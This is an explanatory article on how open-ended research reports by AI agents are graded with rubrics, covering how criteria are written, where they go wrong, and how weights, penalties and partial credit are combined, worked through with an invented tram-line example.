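# Grading AI agents on open-ended web research with rubrics and partial credit

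## What is being graded, and why use a rubric?

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web for anywhere from a minute to an hour, and writes a report that answers it, usually citing web pages for its claims. The agent is built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that let it run searches, open pages and sometimes execute code over many steps. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. Developers and users want to know how good these reports are, but most of the questions people ask such agents have no answer key. Evaluators therefore use rubrics, which are lists of small, checkable requirements that a grader works through one at a time.

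### From the question to the report

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 open-ended research questions. In one example of a loosely specified request, a person wants to move into a career with strong growth and asks what to consider. This question has no single correct answer. An agent has to work out what the person would need to know (pay, retraining, the state of the job market), search for each, open promising pages, follow up what they contain, compare sources that disagree, and condense the findings into a readable text with links.

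These tasks can require a lot of reading. In *Mind2Web 2*, Gou, Huang and colleagues (2025) had seven people work by hand through 30 tasks from their benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. On average, people spent 18 minutes on a task and visited 110 webpages across eight websites. The most pages visited for one task was 375. These figures are underestimates because participants sometimes skipped steps and could give up after an hour. When ten AI systems attempted the benchmark, their average answer lengths ranged from 160 to 3,357 words.

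So a grader may face two good texts that differ in nearly every way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, lists further difficulties: experts may disagree on whether a report is comprehensive, a market scan and a scientific review need different standards, and the facts shift as web pages change.

An invented case makes it easier to compare ways of marking. Someone asks an agent which three tram lines a region opened last year, how long each one is and what it cost, and which was cheapest per kilometre. Neither the region nor the lines exist. Suppose that the true figures are these:

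| Line | Length | Cost | Cost per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 km | €240 million | €30 million |
| B | 12 km | €300 million | €25 million |
| C | 10 km | €200 million | €20 million |

The agent finds lines A and B and gives their lengths and costs correctly. It misses line C, which is the cheapest, so it wrongly names B as the cheapest. This question is much more closed than the one about careers, but an answer can still be partly right, which makes marking awkward.

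### Marking against one short answer

The simplest way to grade an agent is to check whether its answer matches a stored correct answer, which evaluators call exact match. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions graded this way. A typical hard question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the smaller figure, find that person's astronaut group, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. The stored answer is "White; 5876". The instructions to the agent specify how to use commas and units so that a short program can compare the answers.

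Mialon and colleagues had a respectable reason for this design. They saw the alternative as having one language model grade another, which they distrusted because the grader may have subtle biases, such as preferring whichever option comes first, and may be weaker than the system being tested. When a question really has one fixed answer, exact match avoids the problem with almost no effort.

Benchmark builders have to go out of their way to get questions with one fixed answer. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how the question writers for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, began with a known fact and added conditions until that fact was the only possible answer. They then checked that a handful of simple searches would not find it, and made the question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. The resulting answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Gou and colleagues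 call this a compromise, because it makes automatic marking possible but makes the questions less like what users really ask.

Agents now do very well on such questions. A table in R&D World (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 84.4% on BrowseComp and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0%, or 93.3% when several agents work together. Yet GPT-5.5 scored only 33.37% on *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the best result among nine models. Each task there is a grid of eight entities (usually companies) by eight questions, like a larger version of the tram table, and each of the 64 cells is marked separately. Much of the gap must come from the content, since most cells require calculation or inference from several sources. Xie and colleagues also replaced each model's own search tools with a common set. For both reasons, comparing GPT-5.5's two scores cannot isolate the effect of the marking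 method. The scores do suggest that an agent's success at finding one hidden fact is a poor guide to how well it handles a long answer with many parts.

Grading the tram question by exact match requires an answer key, most naturally "line C". The agent wrote "line B", so it scores 0, the same as an agent that found nothing. An agent that guessed C and invented every figure would get full marks. Using the whole table as the key would catch the lucky guess, but the report on A and B would still score 0, and a longer key creates more chances for a harmless mismatch. Anthropic mentions a benchmark whose graders rejected "96.12" because they expected "96.124991…". After this and other faults were fixed and the setup was made less restrictive, the tested model's score rose from 42% to 95%.

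### Marking with one overall number

A grader can instead read the whole report and give it a mark from 1 to 10. This works for any question and any wording, and many people would mark an essay this way. But if the tram report gets a 6, a reader can't tell from the number whether a line was missing, a cost was wrong or the prose was clumsy, and two graders who gave it a 6 may have had different faults in mind. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that combining many qualities into one number takes a strong judge, and that the result is hard to reproduce and hides the reasoning behind it.

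There is similar evidence from research reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models could pick the best of two, three or four reports on the same question. It kept the reports in each group close in length so that wordiness would not affect the choice. Without a rubric, language models did better when they compared reports side by side than when they marked each one separately, and one of their recurrent errors was to judge by unsuitable qualities. The rankings treated as correct came from rubrics written for each question, with a human check afterwards, so the test measures how far marks given without a rubric differ from rubric-based ones. It cannot establish that rubrics are right. Side-by-side comparison was more accurate, but it produces only a ranking, so it would place the tram report above or below another without recording that line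 C was missing.

### What a rubric is

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. It sorts marking schemes by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic scheme gives one overall verdict, an analytic scheme marks qualities such as depth and clarity separately, and an atomic scheme reduces everything to yes-or-no propositions. Many benchmarks for research agents use atomic schemes or something close to them.

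Each entry in a rubric is a *criterion*, one checkable statement such as "gives the cost of line A". A criterion usually has a *weight*, the number of points a report earns for meeting it. If the weight is negative, the criterion describes a fault, and a report with that fault loses points. The decision on a single criterion is a *verdict*: met, not met or, in some schemes, partly met. Experts can give the verdicts, but this becomes very expensive with thousands of criteria and a stream of new agents to test, so most benchmarks use a language model, called a *model judge*. *Partial credit* is any score between zero and full marks for an answer that is incomplete or partly wrong.

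The benchmark of Sharma and colleagues has 2,593 criteria, 20 to 43 per question, with weights from −5 to 5. The meaning of "rubric" varies between benchmarks. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and workplace research, it means a single pass-or-fail requirement, so the 4,014 rubrics are criteria in the sense just given, about 20 per task. Benchmarks also need a rule for when a report meets a criterion. In one benchmark used in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which presents a recent research agent, the agent's report must contain the required fact or inference, and numbers must match explicitly. Under this rule, a tram report that described line B as "a little over ten kilometres" long would lose the point for the line's length.

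A rubric for the tram question might have ten criteria of equal weight:

| Criterion | How many | Met by the agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Names the line | 3 | 2 |
| Gives its length | 3 | 2 |
| Gives its cost | 3 | 2 |
| Says which line was cheapest per kilometre | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** |

A plain count gives 6 out of 10. This matches the overall mark imagined earlier, but readers can now see from the ten verdicts that all four lost points trace back to line C. They can't see this if the evaluator publishes only the total. Sharma and colleagues warn that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or a sound report that lacks polish.

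A list of expected facts also protects against mistaking a neat but incomplete report for a complete one. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave model judges a question, a complete reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. The judges were supposed to choose "partly" for a correct answer with pieces missing. One dataset, ASQA, has ambiguous questions with several correct sub-answers, and Zhang made its incomplete candidates by keeping only the first half of the sub-answers. The table gives the share of these candidates that each judge recognised as incomplete.

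| What the judge did | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for each fact of the reference in the answer | 95% | 87% | 74.5% |
| Formed one overall judgement | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Checked each claim of the answer against the reference | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% |

The tram example helps explain the bottom row, which looks surprising at first. The report's figures on lines A and B are all true, but it doesn't mention line C, so a judge who checks the report claim by claim never considers that line. Chen and colleagues cite Zhang's work as a warning that splitting up a judgement can make omissions harder to see. On these figures, the warning holds for judges who split up the answer, whereas a rubric like the tram one splits up what the answer should contain.

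Checking an answer against the reference fact by fact does not always help. On a second dataset, where answers are plain lists, a single overall judgement was more than 99% accurate, and the fact-by-fact check added cost but almost no accuracy. Zhang also labelled 60 ASQA cases by hand under a more forgiving standard of completeness. On those cases, judges that checked the answer's own claims agreed with the labels more often than judges that formed an overall judgement. A list of expected facts is worth the trouble when completeness matters, for example when someone asks for three tram lines and the answer gives only two.

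### Zero or six?

Exact match gives the tram report 0, and a plain count gives it 6 out of 10. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, reasoning that an agent that gets most of the way is better than one that fails immediately, and that scores should reflect this. That seems right for a reader compiling a list of new tram lines, who can use two of the three entries unchanged. For a reader who wanted to know which line to copy, 6 seems generous, because the report points them to the wrong one. But 6 is still more informative than 0, since a blank page would also get 0.

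Giving partial credit also changes how real agents score. OpenAI Deep Research, the best of the ten systems that Gou and colleagues tested in 2025, averaged 0.54 out of 1 with partial credit but met every requirement on only 28% of the tasks.

Whether to trust a score like the 6 depends on the criteria, how the points are added up, and the verdicts, each of which can be wrong on its own. The criteria should include what a knowledgeable reader would want, and nothing that a good report could reasonably leave out. Adding up the points by a plain count gives the length of line A the same weight as the conclusion, and it deducts four points for what was arguably one mistake. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports no consistent gain from changing the weighting once the criteria and verdicts are fixed, so the weighting may matter less than the quality of the criteria, at least on the tasks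 in that study. The verdicts are right if an expert, given the same report and the same ten criteria, would have ticked the same six.

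## How are the tasks and criteria written?

A benchmark needs questions worth researching and, for each one, a rubric listing what a good report would contain. Some builders start with a question and work out the criteria themselves, while others take both the question and the criteria from a text that already contains good answers. The two methods tend to produce different kinds of faults in the rubric.

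### Starting from a question

Sharma and colleagues had people write all the questions and criteria. They gathered ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. Three people worked on each question. The first wrote the question and draft criteria. The second criticised the draft and revised it with the first until they had a version to approve. The third reviewed the result independently and made the final changes. The criteria cover what the question explicitly asks for and what a well-informed reader would expect without asking. For example, a report explaining a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs.

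This work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. Sharma and colleagues call all three people experts, meaning that they have a strong scientific or technical background and are good at designing and evaluating tasks. The writers kept to subjects they knew, but the history questions, for example, didn't have to be written by a historian. These are able generalists, and a specialist would probably have added most to the unstated expectations.

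No language model drafted any of the criteria. Sharma and colleagues worried about anchoring, where someone who checks a ready-made list may accept its framing of the task and overlook what it leaves out.

The search company Perplexity accepted that risk in *DRACO* (2026) and put more effort into finding realistic questions. It sampled 1,000 difficult requests that people had sent to its own research agent in September and October 2025. A request counted as difficult if the user gave the previous answer a thumbs-down or otherwise seemed unhappy. A language model removed personal details, then made the requests more specific and often broader. For example, a question about the pay of Google's chief executive might become a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple. Further filtering left 100 tasks, which reflect real needs, though no user typed them in their final form.

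Perplexity recruited 26 specialists to write the criteria, including medical professionals, attorneys and financial analysts. One specialist drafted each rubric in conversation with a language model, usually in 45 to 60 minutes. A second specialist proposed revisions and could recommend dropping the task. The rubric then went through a trial run, and two more people gave it a final review.

### Starting from an answer

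*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) bases its 132 tasks on thorough articles by experts, using each article's findings as a list of what a report on the same subject could contain. Criteria were first extracted from the articles automatically. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, they then went through self-evaluation, manual revision and expert review. This process produced 9,430 criteria, and the experts spent over 400 hours on them, or about two and a half minutes per criterion.

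An agent could do well on such a task by finding the article and copying it, so the rules forbid agents from consulting it. Even the strongest systems that Li and colleagues tested met fewer than half of the criteria. The top score on a later leaderboard, Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, is 56.1% on a slightly smaller public set.

Some of the missing points may not be the agents' fault. One expert's article reflects that expert's choices, and another competent author might have left out half of it. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much these choices differ in Chinese financial research. It sorted 3,079 reports from 64 institutions into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate and create value. Language models extracted the questions each report answered and merged equivalent ones within each type. In the median type, an average report covered only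 54% of the type's questions.

Writing a rubric from a single report affects the scores. Wang and colleagues took the topic of each task from one report. When they marked ten agents only on the questions that this report covered, completeness scores rose by 10.5 points, and about one pair of agents in five swapped places compared with the ranking from the full set of questions (Kendall's τ = 0.60). Experts in other fields may agree more on what to cover, but a rubric from a single article probably measures in part how closely a report resembles that article.

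Wang and colleagues therefore wrote criteria for each type of report. For an oil and gas producer, a report should state what gives the company an advantage, compare it with named competitors on like-for-like figures, and consider what could erode the advantage. These criteria contain no company names or dates, so they can be reused for many tasks. However, they test only whether an analysis is present, not whether its facts are right. For the tram question, a report with three invented costs would pass a criterion such as "gives the cost of each line". The merging was also imperfect. When the first author checked 297 of the original questions against the merged versions, 78% of the matches were faithful, 15% were partly faithful and 7% were not faithful.

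Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) automated nearly the whole process in *DRBench Pro*. They chose 48 Wikipedia articles, two for each of 24 subject areas, and followed links up to three steps from each, while Claude Opus 4.8 selected which links to keep. This produced a tree of about 1,500 articles for each starting article. The model then picked three groups of ten branches from each tree. It wrote one broad research question for each group and turned every link in the group into a criterion. A report meets a criterion by covering the relationship between the two linked subjects.

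Each task has more than 300 criteria, none of which the agent sees. Huang and colleagues read all 144 questions and rated every one as worth researching and answerable from public sources. They also compared 24 of the questions with 7,385 titles of linked articles to check whether the wording revealed the criteria, and found eight leaks. Both checks were of the questions rather than the criteria. A link between two Wikipedia articles is weak evidence that a reader would want the connection in a report, so an agent may lose points for sensibly leaving it out.

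| Benchmark | Source of the questions | First draft of the criteria | Tasks | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Forums, Q&A sites, brainstorming | A person | 101 | 2,593 |
| *DRACO* | Requests from Perplexity users | A specialist with a model | 100 | 3,934 |
| Li and colleagues | Articles by experts | Automatic extraction | 132 | 9,430 |
| Wang and colleagues | Financial research reports | Models | 99 | 8,160 |
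| Huang and colleagues | Wikipedia links | A model | 144 | 44,102 |

### What makes a criterion markable?

Whoever writes a criterion, two graders who read the same report should usually reach the same verdict on it. Here is a bad criterion for the tram question:

- Gives accurate and up-to-date costs for the new lines.

Suppose a criterion requires accurate, up-to-date costs for "the lines", and the agent's report has the right costs for lines A and B but omits line C. One grader might tick the criterion because every cost in the report is right, while another might not because one is missing. Neither can tell whether a cost of €240 million is accurate without knowing the true figure. "Up-to-date" is also unclear, since the cost of a construction project can change for years after opening and the criterion sets no date. A grader who sees the criterion on its own, as model judges often do,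 won't know which lines are meant.

Suppose that the region published final accounts on 1 March. The criterion could then become three:

- States that tram line A cost €240 million, give or take €5 million (regional accounts, 1 March).
- States that tram line B cost €300 million, give or take €5 million (regional accounts, 1 March).
- States that tram line C cost €200 million, give or take €5 million (regional accounts, 1 March).

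Each criterion now contains a single fact and everything a grader needs to check it. The report meets the first two criteria and fails the third. The margin still needs some thought, because a report that put line A at "about a quarter of a billion euros" would fail. A builder who thinks that is unfair can widen the margin.

Even criteria that people have carefully reviewed can fall short of this. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, needed criteria with clear right answers to test model judges. They drew on four existing benchmarks, including those of Sharma and colleagues and Li and colleagues, and audited 300 criteria before starting. They removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. These criteria called for a personal preference, depended on information the grader didn't have, combined several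 independent conditions, or could not be settled from the available evidence. One example was a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no source or date attached.

Because rubrics are long, even a low rate of faulty criteria can affect most of them. The rubrics of Sharma and colleagues average about 26 criteria. If 6% of criteria were faulty and the faults were randomly distributed, a rubric of that length would have one or two faulty criteria on average, and about four in five rubrics would have at least one.

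*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed catalogue of eight kinds of fault, which three specialists described after examining 85 rubrics. One is the use of words such as "clear" or "comprehensive" with no indication of what would count. Another is a requirement that a grader could check in principle but has no means of checking, such as "totals are correct" for 30 invoices when the rubric doesn't give the totals. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the same catalogue to medical benchmarks, says such a criterion may lack reference facts, sources, a time scope or a procedure for checking.

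A criterion can also be too precise. If the tram rubric required the costs to appear in a table, graders would agree on the score, but a good report that gave the costs in prose would lose points for no good reason. Qi and colleagues have a separate fault category for criteria that are needlessly strict or aim at the wrong task. Their annotators agreed less often on this category than on any other, probably because deciding what is needless takes judgment.

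To see how much these faults matter in practice, Qi and colleagues looked at cases where a model judge used a generated rubric to choose between two answers that people had also compared. The rubrics had an average of 3.66 kinds of fault when the judge disagreed with the people and 3.15 when it agreed. The difference is statistically significant but small (the correlation is 0.16), so most of the disagreement must have other causes.

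### Short examples and long rewrites

Some criteria can't be reduced to a number. For example, a report on trams might earn credit for explaining why line C was cheap, and there could be several good explanations. The rubric writer can then include examples in the criterion: "gives a reason for line C's low cost (e.g. it reuses an old railway, or it needed no new bridges)".

Sharma and colleagues tested whether such examples help. They had a model remove the short bracketed examples from their original criteria and leave the rest unchanged. In a separate condition, a model expanded the original criteria. They then measured how well a model judge's verdicts matched those of human experts, using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the judge's performance over the possible verdicts. For reports by Google's Gemini agent, with criteria marked as met or not met, macro F1 was 0.733 without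 examples, 0.760 with the original wording and 0.564 after expansion. Across three agents, and with or without a "partly met" verdict, including examples raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.04, while expanding the criteria lowered it by 0.15 to 0.22.

The instructions for the expansion make the drop less surprising. The model had to turn each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words, with definitions and further examples, and to "add any information that may be missing". "Gives the cost of line A" could easily become a requirement to give the cost of construction, vehicles and land, the price year and the source of the funding. A report that gives only a figure of €240 million would meet the original criterion but fail the expanded one. If the experts marked against the original wording, the judge was in effect marking a different requirement. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the expansion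 shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

The paper concludes that automated expansion cannot replace expert curation. Its experiment supports that for finished criteria, which a builder should not have a model elaborate. The experiment is weaker evidence against having a model write short criteria from scratch, because it did not test that.

### The case for generated criteria

Writing criteria by hand takes a lot of time. Sharma and colleagues spent more than an hour of human work per criterion, much longer than the two and a half minutes of review in the benchmark of Li and colleagues, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first includes writing the questions. Huang and colleagues produced 17 times as many criteria as Sharma and colleagues, too many for any team to write by hand. They can also trace every criterion to a passage on Wikipedia, whereas a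 criterion that an expert writes from their own knowledge may have no written source.

Generated criteria can also be easy to mark. The same model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro F1 of 0.893 against human-reviewed verdicts on the criteria of Huang and colleagues, and at most 0.760 on those of Sharma and colleagues. The difference is probably due in part to the single, simple form that all of Huang and colleagues' criteria share.

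Qi and colleagues compared human-written rubrics with generated ones directly. The table gives the share of rubrics in which their annotators found each fault.

| Fault | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Vague words with no explanation | 53% | 87% |
| Several requirements in one criterion | 26% | 60% |
| Nothing to check a fact against | 42% | 47% |
| Wrong or needlessly strict requirement | 63% | 20% |
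| Missing something the question calls for | 47% | 37% |

These rates are far above 6% partly because a single bad criterion marks a whole rubric as faulty. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the sample is small, mixes research questions with coding, creative writing and ordinary chat, and draws the two groups from different datasets. Still, it is plausible that models wrote broad, vague criteria, while people wrote more specific ones that sometimes demanded the wrong thing. Qi and colleagues recommend generating a broad draft and having experts make it more specific, which is roughly what Perplexity and Li and colleagues did. Sharma and colleagues' worry about anchoring is a fair objection to this approach, but they don't report how strong the effect is.

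A model may also write criteria that favor models from its own family. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to build their benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first on it. To check whether this was a coincidence, they had Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, build new link trees, questions and criteria from the same starting articles. They compared four agents on ten cases from each version. Scores are percentages that combine the breadth and depth of a report's coverage, and a rank of 1 is best.

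| Agent | Score, Claude-built | Score, Kimi-built | Mean rank, Claude-built | Mean rank, Kimi-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8 | 40.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7 | 34.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1 | 25.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Claude stayed first, but its lead over Grok fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, and their average ranks became almost equal. Lower scores overall don't explain this, because the lead also shrank relative to the spread of scores within each case. But Claude's lead over Sonar Reasoning Pro grew slightly in points, which is odd if the only change was that Claude lost the advantage of a test written by a Claude model. The differences could also come from Kimi having written different questions as well as different criteria, or from chance, since there were only ten cases. Claude's strong showing doesn't seem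 to depend entirely on a Claude model having written the test, but it is much less clear whether Claude is really better than Grok at these tasks.

### Trying out a rubric before using it

Some faults only show up when a grader applies the rubric to a real report. After the second specialist accepted a rubric, Perplexity ran its own agent on the task and graded the agent's report. A score above 90% meant that the task was too easy or the rubric too lenient, and the rubric went back to the first specialist. This happened with about 45% of the tasks.

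The trial can only catch rubrics that are too lenient. A rubric that requires the wrong things also produces a low score, so it would pass. The trial also tunes the tasks to the weaknesses of a single agent, Perplexity's. That should have put the agent at a disadvantage, yet it came first in the published results with 70.5%, so this step at least can't explain its win.

Marking reports from several models gives more information than marking reports from one. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an automated system that builds benchmarks and checks, among other things, that stronger models score higher on them. On one 40-task benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76%, version 4.7 scored 62% and version 4.6 scored 54%, as expected. The paper acknowledges that requiring this order could exclude tasks at which an older model really is better. Scores can also come out in the expected order despite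 a fault. In an earlier trial, Opus 4.5 scored 0% because the setup contained an invalid model name.

Graders also need a trial. Peng and colleagues gave several professional annotation teams a pilot set of criteria, kept the most accurate team in each domain, and revised the marking instructions to prevent the errors the pilot revealed.

Builders can also check the scoring by grading control submissions, which are answers whose proper score they know in advance. The simplest control is an empty answer. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that τ-bench, a well-known test of AI agents, counted empty responses as successes. To guard against such errors, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, automatically checks that missing or invalid work gets the lowest possible score and that the unchanged starting design gets its expected baseline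 score.

Research rubrics need this check too, particularly if they contain negative criteria. Perplexity's secondary measure, the pass rate, gives the same credit for avoiding a fault as for supplying a fact. About a tenth of its criteria describe faults, so a blank answer would have a pass rate of roughly 10%, unless some of those criteria penalise saying nothing. The main score doesn't have this problem because avoiding a fault earns no points.

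Wang and colleagues used subtler controls. They deleted passages from reports, and scores fell on the analyses those passages had contained. Padding reports with extra text produced no detectable rise in scores.

Four controls would be enough to start testing the tram rubric, which has ten equally weighted criteria. A blank page should score 0, and a report with the full table and the right conclusion should score 10. The agent's report should still score 6 after someone adds three paragraphs on the history of trams. The last control is a report that lists all three lines and gives C as the cheapest, but has made-up figures for every length and cost. It should score 4. If it scores 10, the criteria probably don't include the true figures.

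## How are criteria weighted and added up?

So far every criterion in the tram rubric has been worth one point. When the weights differ, the usual score is the number of points a report earns, divided by the number that a faultless report would earn:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Each w is a criterion's weight. Each v is the verdict on that criterion, which is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if it doesn't, though some benchmarks also allow a value in between. Sharma and colleagues use this formula. Perplexity's *DRACO* also uses it, with an extra rule for negative totals.

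Suppose the tram rubric gives 1 point for each name and each length, 2 for each cost and 5 for the conclusion. A report can earn at most 3 + 3 + 6 + 5 = 17 points. The agent's report earns 2 for names, 2 for lengths and 4 for costs, so it scores 8/17, or 0.47, compared with 0.60 under equal weights. The report loses 9 of 17 points for missing line C, instead of 4 of 10, because the heavily weighted conclusion depends on that line.

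### Penalties

The tram rubric could penalise the wrong conclusion with an eleventh criterion, "names a line other than C as the cheapest per kilometre", weighted −3. The agent's report meets this criterion, so it loses 3 points and its score falls to 5/17, or 0.29. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so a report without faults can still score 1. A criterion with a negative weight has to describe the fault, because meeting it loses points. If this one read "does not name the wrong line" and kept its weight of −3, correct reports would lose the points.

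The penalty makes a wrong conclusion score lower than no conclusion, because a reader is better off with no answer than with a wrong one. Without the penalty, both reports would lose the same five points, and the first two rows of this table would not differ.

| Answer | Equal weights | Weighted | Weighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same report without a conclusion | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
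| "Line C" and nothing else | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "Line B" and nothing else | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| A blank page | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows a drawback of weighting the conclusion so heavily. Once the penalty applies, a lucky guess scores higher than a report with four correct figures. The rubric's writer could lower the conclusion's weight, or award points for it only when the figures supporting it are right.

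An answer that says only "Line B" scores lower than a blank page, because it earns one point for naming a line and loses three. Sharma and colleagues' formula leaves negative scores as they are, while Perplexity raises them to zero. Perplexity's penalties are typically 10 to 25 points outside medicine, but the penalty is 50 points for harmful clinical guidance and can be 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. No criterion in *DRACO* earns more than 20 points, and a medical rubric of average length has about 29 positive criteria, so a 500-point penalty would cancel at least 85% of the available points and probably all of them.

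Without a floor, one such penalty could distort an agent's average. On a rubric worth 100 points, an otherwise perfect report with a 500-point fault would score −4 instead of 1, which would lower the average over 100 tasks by five percentage points. A floor of zero limits the drop to one percentage point, but it also gives a dangerous report the same score as a blank page.

A rubric with only penalties needs a different scoring rule because its positive weights add up to zero. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source program for grading with rubrics, starts the score at 1 and lowers it in proportion to the penalties a report triggers.

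### Scales of importance

Most weights are an expert's opinion of how much a criterion matters, expressed on a fixed scale. An earlier model is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), in which physicians gave each criterion for a medical conversation between −10 and +10 points. Sharma and colleagues use a narrower range and describe each level:

| Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Mandatory: without it the report is fundamentally flawed |
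| 2 or 3 | Important, but not essential |
| 1 | A welcome extra |
| −1 | A minor flaw, such as a tangent |
| −2 or −3 | A significant error or poor advice |
| −4 or −5 | An error that makes the report harmful or invalidates its reasoning |

A report can miss a "mandatory" criterion and still score well. If a rubric has 25 positive criteria worth 3 points on average, a report that misses only one 5-point criterion scores 93%. Sharma and colleagues therefore also break down failures by importance. In most categories, agents failed mandatory criteria more often than optional ones. The exception was the category of things a reader would expect without asking, where most failures were on optional criteria.

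On this scale, each line's name in the tram question arguably deserves 4 points instead of the 1 given above, because the user asked for all three lines and a report that doesn't name them is fundamentally flawed. With 4 points for each name, 2 for each length and each cost, and 5 for the conclusion, the agent scores 16/29, or 0.55. A reasonable person could choose either set of weights, so the same report could get 0.47 or 0.55.

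*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) weights each criterion from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). Its 65 questions are about open problems in AI research. For each question, one AI researcher drafted the criteria and weights, and a second reviewed them and revised them with the first. There are no negative weights, so scores can't fall below zero.

Xu and colleagues also compared five model judges with human experts on ten reports. Agreement, measured by F1, was 0.01 to 0.05 higher when each verdict counted in proportion to its criterion's weight. The judges may have made slightly fewer mistakes on the most heavily weighted criteria, but ten reports are too few to be sure.

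When criteria are weighted only on an importance scale, a category with many minor criteria can outweigh a category with few criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build financial spreadsheets, gives each category a fixed share of the score. It divides that share among the category's criteria according to their importance, and if one doesn't apply to a task, its part goes to the others in the category. When all 129 criteria apply, their weights range from 0.08% of the score for using the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

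### Shares passed down a tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) divides the score at many levels. In this OpenAI benchmark, agents try to reproduce the experiments of 20 machine-learning papers. Each paper's rubric, which one of its authors helped write, is a tree. The whole task is at the top and branches into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller and smaller requirements. A judge gives verdicts only on the leaves, the criteria at the ends of the branches. The score at every point above them is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

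A tree for the tram question could start with two branches, the table of lines (weight 2) and the conclusion (weight 1). The table branches into three equally weighted lines, and each line into a name (1), a length (1) and a cost (2). The agent gets full marks for lines A and B and nothing for C, so its table scores 2/3. Its conclusion scores 0, which makes the total (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3, or 0.44. A single leaf's share of the total is the product of the shares along the path from the root to that leaf. The cost of line A is therefore worth 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/4, or one ninth of the total.

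The advantage of the tree is that adding detail to one part doesn't increase that part's weight. Suppose the rubric writer adds a one-point criterion for each line's opening date, and the agent gives the dates for A and B. In the flat list, the agent's score rises from 8/17, or 0.47, to 10/20, or 0.50, because the table now makes up more of the total. In the tree, the score stays at 0.44 because the dates share the marks already set aside for each line.

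Weighting matters a great deal in rubrics as long as those of Starace and colleagues, which have 8,316 leaf criteria in total. The longest rubric has 1,963, of which 1,815 check whether particular pieces of code ran and only 22 check whether the results match the paper. If every leaf counted equally, matching the results would be worth about 1% of the score. Arranging the criteria in a tree lets the rubric's writers give the results more weight, but they still have to decide how much more. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid.

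### Counting the experts who include a fact

An evaluator can weight a fact by counting how many experts mention it, instead of asking an expert how important it is. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced this idea in 2004 as the Pyramid method, for marking summaries. Several people summarise the same texts, and each fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible with that number of facts. The name comes from the shape of the result, with the few facts that everyone mentions at the top and the many that only one person mentions at the bottom.

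TREC, a long-running series of search and question-answering evaluations in the United States, used a simpler division. For questions such as "Who was this person?", an assessor listed the relevant facts, called nuggets, and marked each one as vital or merely okay. Only vital nuggets counted towards the share of facts found, but okay nuggets let an answer run longer before it lost marks for padding. Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman later combined the two methods by having several assessors vote on whether a nugget was vital and using the votes as its weight.

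Counting how many experts mention a fact avoids choosing numbers on a scale, but how common a fact is doesn't always match how important it is. If five transport specialists answered the tram question, all five would probably give the names, lengths and costs of the three lines and the conclusion, so these would all have equal weight again. If only one specialist noticed that the published cost of line B left out the vehicles, that fact would get the lowest weight, even though it could overturn the comparison between A and B.

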